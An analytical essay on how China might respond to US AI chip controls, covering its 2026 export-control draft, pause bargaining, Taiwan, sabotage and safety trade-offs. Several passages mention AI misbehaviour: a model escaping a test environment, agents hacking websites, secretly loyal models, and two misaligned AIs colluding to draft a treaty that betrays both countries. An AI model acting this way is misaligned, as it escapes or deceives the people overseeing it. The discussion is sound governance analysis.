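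Less prominent writers told more of the story. On a personal blog, Liu Wei described the pooling of Chinese research, the espionage and the Chinese AI that betrays its makers, and called China by the nickname "East Big". A post on the programmers' site Juejin, which covered the theft and even Taiwan but was labelled as science fiction, had 24 views two weeks later.

The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about the forecast drew more than 155,000 views. Several contributors objected to the portrayal of China as the villain, and others dismissed the scenario as half science fiction or suspected that it was meant to influence American policy. A few responded by urging Beijing to take a harder line with the United States or to take Taiwan. This is a very small example of how denial might provoke a race, because these readers became more hawkish after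 reading an American account of holding China back, but they don't set Chinese policy.

It isn't clear who removed the Chinese plot. Authors may have censored themselves, editors may have asked for cuts, or officials may have given instructions. The Chinese authorities didn't block the AI 2027 website, although in one of its endings a coup brings down the Chinese government. They may not have regarded competition over AGI as an urgent matter of national security, or they may have ignored the site because so few people were reading it. This was 18 months before the government proposed treating China's best models as controlled technology.

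### The October 2026 draft: guarding assets, or guarding against danger?

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed new limits on technology exports in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement 48. The proposal would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The public had until 15 November to comment, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance since the day of the announcement.

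For AI models, the draft would require a licence to export the core technology of any model that meets one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is at a "global leading" level, which means a place in the world's top ten in public rankings of performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or similar qualities.

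Core technology includes the weights, source code, architecture and training methods. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the three conditions apply to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category of sensitive information. But ChinaTalk (2026) and the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, which both analysed the draft in detail, treat the conditions as sufficient even if a model wasn't trained on important data. The law firm reads training on important data as a separate reason to require a licence, and training on the even more sensitive "core data" as a reason for a ban.

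President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the first threshold, and no released Chinese model is thought to have reached it. According to ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold. Four recent Chinese models do pass the 2-trillion-parameter test: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

Chinese models can be so large and still use so little compute because of a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each token, or piece of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter for every token. One Qwen model has 2.4 trillion parameters, and its name suggests that 95 billion are active at a time. Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ calculations, compared with 7 trillion if all its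 parameters were active. A compute threshold alone would therefore miss the best models of a country that is short of chips. The size test catches them, although a developer could avoid it by making a model slightly smaller.

How the draft treats a model above the thresholds depends on how it leaves China. The Commerce Ministry explained the differences in answers to reporters, which IT Home, a Chinese technology site, republished:

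| How foreigners get the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not covered |
| As a light version on their own devices | Not covered |
| From weights or papers that are already public | Not covered |
| From weights the developer newly publishes as open source | Licence, in most cases granted at once |
| From the developer's own data centre abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
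| From a copy installed on a foreign customer's machines | Licence |

Some features of the draft suggest that Beijing now sees AI models as strategic assets. ChinaTalk says the catalogue has in recent years mainly listed technologies, such as rare earth processing, in which China dominates world production and that it can use as leverage. The new entries include designs for advanced AI and memory chips. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say the catalogue helps stop core technologies from leaving the country.

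Companies must also register any change that puts Chinese technology under foreign control. This closes the route taken by Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese regulators later had the deal reversed.

The ministry gives safety as a main reason for the rules. Its spokesperson said they would help keep AI under human control and stop attackers from using it against critical infrastructure. The outright bans partly support this. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the prohibited items include AI that writes malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, and high-performance agents used in defence or core government systems. Frontier models would need only a licence.

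The treatment of open models doesn't fit either explanation very well. A government that saw its best models as weapons in a race wouldn't let companies give them to the Americans almost automatically. Nor would one that worried mainly about misuse, because nobody can recall published weights and attackers can run them on their own machines. The exemption makes most sense if Beijing is competing on deployment and protecting its industry, so that it wants foreigners to use Chinese models but not to buy the companies or the know-how behind them.

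Companies seem to have had some influence on the draft. etnet's *DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) cites an account run by the state broadcaster, which said that officials began working on the draft in the first half of 2026 and changed it in response to companies' suggestions. If they did start then, the draft can't have been a reply to the American rule of November. The same account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered under the new system and completed their open releases and foreign licensing.

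Even so, developers have become more careful about what they release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have made their recent models less capable of cyberattacks, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. The draft ban may explain part of this, but Z.ai was already reviewing GLM-5.3 for security risks before publishing its weights in August. Chinese labs also had new reasons to worry. Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, and in October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Removing such abilities from a public model is a sign of caution about misuse, but it needn't slow research inside a lab.

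The licensing system would also help Beijing if it decided to race, because officials will know who is sending which technology abroad and could stop approving open releases without a new law. If they began to refuse those licences while letting Chinese companies train the same models as fast as they liked, a concern for safety would not easily explain the refusals.

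## Would China seek an agreement, or threaten force?

If Beijing believed it was losing a race to superintelligence, it might be unable to speed up because it is short of chips. It could instead try to slow the United States down, by agreement or by force. In the scenarios and games that include a pause, China usually wants one and the United States usually refuses. In the first ending of AI 2027, the US president refuses because he is winning. The player in "Optimal China" also failed to get a pause.

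### Who would sign a deal?

In the example with invented numbers for "Optimal China", the two countries could agree only to an even split, but real governments could agree on other terms. Suppose again that the future is worth 100 points. The first country to reach superintelligence gets all of them if it keeps the AI under control, and both countries get nothing if the AI escapes. This time, the two countries can instead stop racing and divide the points in any proportion they like.

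Suppose the United States has a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, and the winner has a 20 per cent chance of losing control. If winning and keeping control is worth 100 points, racing is worth 60 points to the United States (0.75 × 0.8 × 100) and 20 to China. A deal would give them 100 points to divide, compared with 80 from racing, so both would gain from any deal that gave the United States between 60 and 80. The United States would refuse an even split, because it would get only 50.

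| US chance of getting there first | Risk of losing control | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China | US share in deals both prefer | Would the US accept an even split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40 | 40 | 40–60 | Yes |
| 75% | 20% | 60 | 20 | 60–80 | No |
| 95% | 20% | 76 | 4 | 76–96 | No |
| 75% | 50% | 37.5 | 12.5 | 37.5–87.5 | Yes |
| 95% | 50% | 47.5 | 2.5 | 47.5–97.5 | Yes |

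As the American lead grows, China becomes willing to accept almost anything and the United States asks for almost everything, but both would still prefer some deals to racing because a race risks losing control of AI. At a 20 per cent risk, the range of possible deals is 20 points wide. At 50 per cent it is 50 points wide, enough for even a strong favourite to accept an even split. With no risk, every point one country gained would come from the other, and the only reasons to sign would be to avoid the cost of the race and the danger of war.

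The fear has to be shared, though, or the more frightened country will be in a weaker bargaining position. Suppose the United States has its 75 per cent chance and puts the risk from misaligned AI at 5 per cent, while China puts it at 50 per cent. The United States will hold out for 71 points and China will settle for 12.5, so they can still agree. But a worried government has a reason to hide its fear, which makes it harder for the fear to spread.

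Overconfidence can rule out a deal. If the United States thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of winning and China thinks its own chance is 60 per cent, then at a 20 per cent risk they will demand 60 and 48 points respectively, which together are more than the total available. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, sees something like this in the real talks. In remarks reported in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

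In a 1995 article on the causes of war, James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, argued that because fighting destroys things both sides value, there is usually some bargain they would both prefer. Two of his explanations for why they don't reach it fit AI well. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other can't check, and neither can bind itself to keep the bargain later. In the example, the countries can divide the 100 points only if both really stop. The Americans could resume with their lead intact, and China could carry on in a hidden data centre. A president who doesn't expect Beijing to keep its word could therefore refuse even very generous terms.

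### An interest in averting the race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the United States and China both have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence. Either country could lose the race, the competition could start a war, and the winner could lose control of the superintelligence it built. Part of the paper's argument about war resembles the overconfidence problem. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often wrong, so both governments could enter a confrontation expecting to win.

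The danger of losing control gives the two countries something to gain by cooperating, but it doesn't determine the terms of an agreement. An American president could accept everything in the paper and still prefer the 76 points in the table's third row to an even split.

Rendall and colleagues don't think China is obviously racing, at least in public, and they see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. (China's October draft on exporting AI models is a modest step towards such controls.) They worry that American talk of a race could start one, a concern also found in the essay in The Cairo Review. They also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and negotiate afterwards, because it assumes that China wouldn't attack to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence.

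They are cautious about treaties. Governments may not accept the inspections that a limit on AI would need, and better algorithms could eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors of big data centres would miss. They are more hopeful about shared research on AI safety. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States benefited from this without having to trust the Soviets, and no country today would benefit if its rival lost control of a superintelligence.

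In the example, sharing safety research can make a pause harder to agree on. If it cut the risk from 50 to 20 per cent, racing would become worth more to both countries, so a United States with a 75 per cent chance of winning would no longer accept an even split.

### Could Washington trade chips for limits?

Supporters of the controls often say the controls give the United States leverage. In the best version of this argument, the United States trades chips for limits on what China builds with them. Washington could release the chips in batches, each conditional on China declaring its large data centres and letting inspectors in. If China refused an inspection, Washington would withhold the next batch. Chips suit this bargain because they go out of date within a few years, so a promise of future supply keeps its value. The chips could also report their location, which would help the inspectors.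 The language models in GPS-Bench agreed to a similar deal, with weaker chips and joint verification, when their instructions required them to work with rivals.

The trade depends on China believing that the chips will keep coming, and recent American policy gives it little reason to. Washington approved H200 sales in December 2025, but less than a year later Nvidia had stopped shipping them to China. President Trump's remarks in November 2026 were mixed. He suggested on Fox News that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he also said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would be content to sell none, but added that China would then make its own. A Chinese official would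 be unwise to open a secret data centre to inspectors in return for such an uncertain promise of chips.

Americans also have reason to doubt China's promises. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) reports that China is keeping its promise to buy soybeans this year but has made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Its shipments of rare earths, metals that many industries need for magnets and electronics, are still far below their level before last year's trade war. If the two governments can't rely on each other over farm goods and rare earths, which are easy to count, they will find it much harder to do so over AI.

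Beijing may also not want the chips Washington is offering. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to build its own chips. The Chinese government is holding back its companies' orders and could be bluffing to get a better price. But it has done so for months while Chinese labs rationed service to their customers, which makes a bluff seem less likely.

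China seems to want Washington to stop adding restrictions. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". So the United States may have more to trade in chipmaking machines, remote access and production at TSMC than in finished chips. But machines are harder to withdraw than a supply of chips, because the United States couldn't take back one already running in Shanghai, though its manufacturer could refuse to service it. Machines would also help China become independent of American chips, which would then lose their value in bargaining.

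China also has leverage, because it could reimpose its suspended ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Sky News Arabia, citing the Financial Times, reports that China has extended its suspension of some mineral restrictions until January, when the two countries' trade truce also expires. Each government can therefore punish the other for abandoning an agreement. That might help a small agreement last, but it is much less likely to sustain one that requires either country to give up superintelligence.

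### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings, because that might improve the atmosphere. The two governments seem to have done roughly that.

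American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, in talks that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. The governments formally announced the dialogue a few days later, after Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly the same except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". Under both, the countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in or by November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither passage mentions chips or a limit on development.

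Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology policy, told VOA that to set up the incident channel, both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought one likely reason for a notification was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, which agents built on OpenAI's models had already done elsewhere. McGuire thought relations between the two countries might not allow much more than the September results.

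On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month, so they may be counting the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange Bessent expected.

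Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would check it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports a vaguer version from China's official news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Trump went further on his return and announced "joint guardrails", without saying what they would be.

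The American rule on remote access to chips took effect the day the leaders met in Shenzhen, but Trump didn't raise chips in his opening remarks, and China's account of the meeting left them out. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. So the governments aren't bargaining over chips and limits in these talks, at least in public. They have started with measures that help both countries whoever is ahead, such as a warning about a runaway agent.

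China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain, an indirect reference plainly aimed at the American chip controls. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its likely home, and complained of a shortage of AI chips. These proposals call for AI to stay under human control, but they put at least as much weight on every country's right to develop it. If Beijing wanted a mutual pause above all, it would probably have asked for one by now. It has instead asked for access, a say in the rules and an end to the controls, which would make sense if it didn't think anyone was about to win the AI race.

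Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### What would an attack on Taiwan get Beijing?

China could try to capture Taiwan's chip factories, or cut them off from their customers with a blockade.

Capturing TSMC's factories probably wouldn't give China a working supply of AI chips. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the factories inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that TSMC and ASML could remotely disable the most advanced lithography machines. The factories also need thousands of experienced engineers, who might flee or refuse to work. And AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea, and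 Huawei already can't get enough of it.

China might still gain something over several years, since its engineers could study the machines and some Taiwanese staff might stay. But if it attacked because it was a few months behind in AI, it would wait much longer than that for its first useful chips, and would lose many of its existing suppliers in the meantime.

A blockade would require less of China's soldiers and engineers. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so its chip factories would soon be short of electricity and cut off from customers. TSMC makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but the Americans would lose most of their new supply. The chips they already have would still keep them far ahead. If American companies own 70 per cent of the world's 43 million H100-equivalents, they have about 30 million. China has about 3.6 million on its own soil, and Huawei adds fewer than 900,000 a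 year. If American growth stopped and Huawei's continued at that rate, China would need about 30 years to catch up, or about three if Huawei made ten times as many.

As a response to chip scarcity, a blockade would mostly stop the gap from growing. That could help Beijing a lot if it expected the gap to become decisive within a year or two. It would help much less if an American company already had enough chips to reach superintelligence. A blockade might also push the Americans into putting all their chips into one project.

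China could gain more from threatening the blockade than from carrying it out. In the table's third row, racing is worth only 4 points to China. If a blockade or an attack on American data centres were worth 10 points to China after all the damage, China would choose force over racing, and it could demand at least 10 points to hold back. When the race is even, racing is worth 40 points to China, so it would do better to race than attack. A larger American lead therefore gets the United States better terms from China, until China has so little left to lose that force looks attractive.

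### Scarcity and older motives

China has regarded Taiwan as its own territory since long before anyone made AI chips there. Its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 allows "non-peaceful means" under three conditions, none of which concerns chips: Taiwan secedes, something happens that would lead to secession, or peaceful unification becomes impossible. At Shenzhen, Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan and warned that relations could suffer, according to China's foreign ministry. The ministry's account doesn't mention chip controls, which suggests that Taiwan was the dispute Xi wanted people at home to hear about, though an official summary doesn't necessarily reflect his priorities.

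A shortage of chips is more likely to affect when China might attack Taiwan, and how much it would expect to lose, than to be its reason for attacking. Specialists disagree about the size of this effect, and many of them argue over the "silicon shield", the idea that China won't attack Taiwan because it needs the island's chip factories. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that cutting China off from TSMC's best chips weakens this restraint, because China would lose less if the factories stopped. David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations (not the White House adviser of the same name) argued in 2023 that China's dependence on Taiwanese chips wouldn't by itself prevent a war, because politics would decide the matter. If he is right, weakening the shield wouldn't make war much more likely.

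Rendall and colleagues say an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate into war, but they don't try to separate the effect of chip controls from that of racing in general. Supporters of the controls would answer that these limit the Chinese military's AI, which should make Beijing less confident of winning.

The shield argument also applies only partly, because the controls mainly cover the most powerful chips. China still buys huge numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and appliances, and a war would stop those too. If TSMC's reported pause in shipments to companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi became permanent and spread, China would have less to lose. On balance, the controls probably raise the risk of war a little, because they reduce what China would lose in one and make Beijing fear falling behind for good. But this effect looks small compared with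 that of a change in Taiwan's politics or in America's willingness to defend it.

China also has reasons to wait for now. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thinks China has gained ground through this year's summits, including on the American position on Taiwan. Attacking would be a huge gamble if China is already getting some of what it wants through talks.

### Attacks on data centres

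China could attack American AI more directly by sabotaging data centres, as the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction predicts. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme. They think missiles might be, but find it hard to imagine one nuclear power starting a war with another over activity that looks harmless from outside. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction won't risk losing a city in a nuclear war to prevent it.

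They allow for one exception. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than leave Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself very quickly. Open attacks are therefore unlikely at present but more likely when the stakes are highest, and the danger depends on what each government can observe. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a world of mutual sabotage stable only while countries can observe and disrupt each other's projects, and it rates the risk of war in such a world as high. That rating is a judgement, since no such contest has taken place.

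Covert sabotage is easier to imagine, because China could start small and deny it. A corrupted training run or a failed cooling system might delay an American lab by several weeks without anyone proving who was responsible. But the lab could wrongly suspect China, as some players did in RAND's exercise on rogue AI. The new incident channel could help prevent such mistakes if both governments are willing to admit to accidents.

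## What each response would mean for safety

The main dangers are that a misaligned AI could escape human control, that someone could use AI to cause mass harm (by designing a biological weapon, for example), that the United States and China could go to war, and that a small group could use AI to take power and keep it. Each Chinese response would reduce some of these dangers and increase others.

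### One Chinese project instead of many

If Beijing pooled its chips, Chinese labs would no longer race one another, so none would have to skip a test because a domestic rival was about to release a model. The government could set one rule for when to stop training. There would also be fewer sites to protect from thieves and terrorists, and fewer for foreign inspectors to check. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of misuse as low if the United States runs a national project, partly for reasons like these, but rates the risks of loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule as high. These ratings are the judgements of two authors who want an international halt.

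Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also considers a merger on the American side. It tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Rival companies have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's bad practice, and a single project has no such critics. Suppose five labs each have a 30 per cent chance of noticing a flaw in a training method they all use. If they work independently and publish what they find, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of them notices. A merged project could do as well only if it let five teams keep working separately and listened to all of them.

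With fewer independent experts, someone could also more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to them. China has few checks on its leaders, but its private AI companies are at least separate centres of expertise, and pooling would end that separation.

One big site is also easier to attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper arguing that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, makes this point about an American project, but it applies equally to a Chinese one. Forethought adds that an American merger might lead China to merge its own labs. It seems just as likely that a Chinese merger would lead the US to do the same, which would leave the world with two secretive national projects.

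### Which safety features could a Chinese project have?

A government project could be safer than the companies it replaced if its designers planned for safety. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on interviews with experts to propose seven features for an American project. It takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea. The last column of the table below applies its list to China.

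| Feature | Her American version | Could a Chinese project have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Staff report regularly, after each big increase in compute, and when a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Dissenters can stay anonymous | Reports, yes. Protected dissent is doubtful |
| Pauses | Any engineer can stop a training run briefly, and longer stops need senior approval | Easily from the top, much less easily from below |
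| Board | Technical experts have legal power to block training or use of a model | Experts could advise but hardly overrule the Party |
| Audit | One team checks the safety work, and another estimates the risk | In part, if the auditors had real independence |
| Crisis planning | A separate body tracks the rival's progress and plans for emergencies | Yes |
| Verification | Scientists develop ways to check a future treaty | Yes, and China has good reason to want them |
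| Automated research | The board limits how far AI may speed up research and what it may decide | Yes on paper, but hard to keep to while behind |

In China, the main difficulty with emergency reports would be engineers' willingness to make them, rather than the speed of communication. Hastings-Woodhouse's model for these reports is an American intelligence channel that cut the time for urgent news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. China could build something as fast. But in January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19, and an engineer who remembers that might hesitate to stop the country's most important training run.

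American staff might also hesitate to dissent. Hastings-Woodhouse says fear of retaliation has often deterred officials from using existing dissent channels, and that nobody has tested whether the law protects those who do. The bigger difference is that Congress could give the board binding authority, as she wants, whereas China has no legislature independent of the Party that could do the same. But a Chinese leader who became convinced of the danger could stop the project in a day, without persuading shareholders or a court, so the project's safety would depend heavily on whether that leader was told the truth about the danger.

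Following her rules would slow either country down. Before each new stage, such as using a model inside the project, the developers would have to make a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptably low. She thinks nobody can yet write a complete one for models far more advanced than today's, so the project would probably have to pause. Beijing would find a pause especially hard to accept if it had created the project because it was falling behind.

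### A second operator for the same model

The theft of a model's weights shortens the victim's lead and leaves a second government running a model it didn't build. The weights don't include the developer's records of odd behaviour during training, or the separate filters that block dangerous requests. A thief in a hurry might start using the model before studying it.

Suppose the owner has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the model, and the thief, who knows it less well, has a 20 per cent chance. If the two failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 28 per cent. If one hidden flaw would cause both, it could be as low as 20 per cent. Either way, the theft at least doubles the chance that someone loses control. The thief might also find a flaw that the owner had missed, but it could not warn the owner without admitting the theft. Hastings-Woodhouse wants governments to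 plan for talks with whoever holds stolen weights, because nobody can get the weights back.

Theft also makes misuse more likely. Criminals have a second place to steal the model from, and the thief can retrain the model to answer requests that the original would refuse.

The victim would probably become more secretive. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that cutting a project off from outside networks and watching its staff closely could deter talented people from joining. Safety researchers at universities and charities might lose access first, since a company can keep building without them, and fewer people would then be able to question its decisions. Outsiders already see the best models months after their developers do, and AI Futures Project expects that delay to hide a huge gap in capability once AI automates research.

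But if theft works, it may make war less likely. *The Manhattan Trap* describes this as a dilemma for an American project. If China can steal from the project, the United States loses its lead, and if China can't, it has more reason to attack. A company that secured its weights against Chinese spies would reduce the risk of misuse but could increase the risk of war. Theft also makes it harder for one government, or one company's managers, to monopolize the most powerful AI.

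### Racing, and the price of a pause

If China raced harder, it would probably take more risks with its own models, and American developers would have more reason to ignore warnings about theirs. Rendall and colleagues point out that developers who neglect safety can build AGI faster and more easily, and that a race takes time and money away from safety research. They quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind. Some developers have already allowed for this pressure. For example, Anthropic's safety policy, as Hastings-Woodhouse described it in 2025, let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

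*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the race to build superintelligence matters so much only if superintelligence would let its owner defeat any army, and that an AI that powerful would be the worst one to lose control of. It would also have to pull ahead of every rival's AI, which probably means improving so fast that its developers would have little time to learn to control it.

In a collection with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that speed has an advantage, because much of the danger comes from the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge one another. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that rapid development is already leading people to cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or violent conflict. They could both be right, because a shorter wait might reduce the risk of war while making it more likely that someone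 builds an AI they can't control.

To see why the length of the lead matters, suppose the leading American developer finds signs that its newest model is misaligned and needs to pause for four months to fix it. China is now where the developer was either two or twelve months ago. The table shows who would be ahead after the pause in each case if China kept going.

| China's pace during the pause | Lead of two months | Lead of twelve months |
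|---|---|---|
| The same as the leader's before it paused | China is 2 months ahead | The leader is 8 months ahead |
| Half the leader's | They are level | The leader is 10 months ahead |

In the worst case, China gets an equally powerful model halfway through the pause. If that model has a similar flaw and China doesn't stop to fix it, the American pause has delayed the danger by only two months. With a twelve-month lead, the developer can finish the repair and share it before China needs it. As the bottom row shows, a chip shortage could help by slowing China down, so that the same lead lasts longer.

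To see when the developer would choose to pause, suppose that pausing halves the risk of losing control. With the short lead, it also cuts the developer's chance of winning the race from 75 to 40 per cent. With the long lead, it cuts that chance from 95 to 90 per cent. Scored as in the earlier examples, with 100 points for winning and keeping control of the AI and none otherwise, the choice looks like this:

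| Lead | Risk without a pause | Value of carrying on | Value of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 20% | 60 | 36 |
| Twelve months | 20% | 76 | 81 |
| Twelve months | 4% | 91 | 88 |

With a two-month lead, the developer would pause only if it thought the risk was above about 64 per cent, but with a twelve-month lead it would pause at anything above 10 per cent. Both thresholds would be lower if it thought losing to China was better than losing control of AI, as most people presumably do.

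A long lead doesn't guarantee caution, because a developer that thinks the risk is small will carry on however far behind China is (bottom row of the second table). *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that even a leader up to twelve months ahead would lean towards carrying on, and would accept a large risk of an AI takeover to improve its chances of winning.

The leader's closest rival may also be American. If the top American companies are within two months of one another, a company that is a year ahead of China can still pause for only two months before losing its lead, unless the government makes the other American companies pause too. Forethought thinks a government that had merged its AI projects to beat China might find it harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead. Aschenbrenner's plan is for the United States to use part of its lead to work on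 safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the government would want to, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

Four months may also be too short. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that developers might get ten years for safety work with strong international cooperation, one to three years with help from the American government, and two to nine months if they have only a leading company's own lead. He expects that last case to produce a hurried and perhaps "janky" handover to AI. A few extra months would therefore help, but probably wouldn't make the problem easy.

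Developers can also gain time by dropping safety checks, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this exchanges permanent risks for temporary benefits. One assumption behind the case for hurrying, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that another country is racing or probably soon will be. Beijing doesn't appear to be racing yet, so an American developer that skipped the pause now could be taking the risk unnecessarily.

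### What an agreement has to get right

If both countries stop for four months, a developer with a two-month lead keeps that lead. An agreement therefore helps most when the race is close, which is when a country has the most to lose by pausing alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low under an international halt, the best ratings of its four scenarios. It still rates the risk of bad long-term outcomes, such as lasting authoritarian rule, as medium.

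This assumes that both countries really stop. If China secretly carries on, the Americans face the situation in the first table again, but may not know it. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace in a data centre. She therefore wants technology that monitors computations as they happen, perhaps built into the chips. She cites one estimate that this would take several years to develop and deploy, and another that good prototypes might take about 18 months of intense work.

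Governments would need to start that work before they were ready to sign anything. The Americans and Soviets agreed in 1974 to limit the size of their underground nuclear tests, but didn't jointly try out ways to verify the limit until 1988. If AI goes from automating research to superintelligence in a year, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will have no verification equipment ready to install.

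*The Manhattan Trap* is more hopeful about verification because superintelligence needs large buildings, a lot of power and many specialists, all of which a rival can look for. It argues that a secret American project would fail for the same reason. It describes the race as a "trust dilemma", in which each country would rather cooperate as long as the other does. If so, good verification might be enough. But better inspections wouldn't persuade a country to cooperate if it was confident of winning safely.

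Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that an American project that pauses alone tell China about the pause, ideally show it evidence of the danger, and seek a treaty. This would be fairly safe if the project had a twelve-month lead. If the lead were two months, China would learn that it had a chance to get ahead, and the evidence might help it build the same dangerous model.

Waiting too long also means that the AIs end up writing the treaty, as they do in both endings of AI 2027. If only AIs understand the weapons, the chips and the inspection methods, each government has to trust its own AI's account of what it is signing. Two misaligned AIs could then agree on terms that suit them both and betray both countries, so a signed treaty is weak evidence on its own that the world has become safer. To avoid this, people would have to settle the terms, and the tests for each country's AI, while they could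 still check the work themselves.

### Delay at the price of war

A blockade of Taiwan or an attack on data centres could slow AI development almost everywhere by leaving developers with fewer chips for training. Safety researchers might get several more years to work. For people who expect misaligned AI to kill everyone, this delay is the strongest argument that a war might have some benefit.

War could slow the development of superintelligence while putting less capable AIs in charge of more dangerous decisions. It could also slow safety research, which needs chips too, because a government at war would probably use the surviving chips for weapons and intelligence. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would give people less time to decide in a crisis and tempt governments to hand nuclear decisions to machines. They think a weaker country that was losing ground might want something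 like the "dead hand" system the Soviet Union built to help it retaliate if its leaders were dead. An enemy could deliberately mislead such a system.

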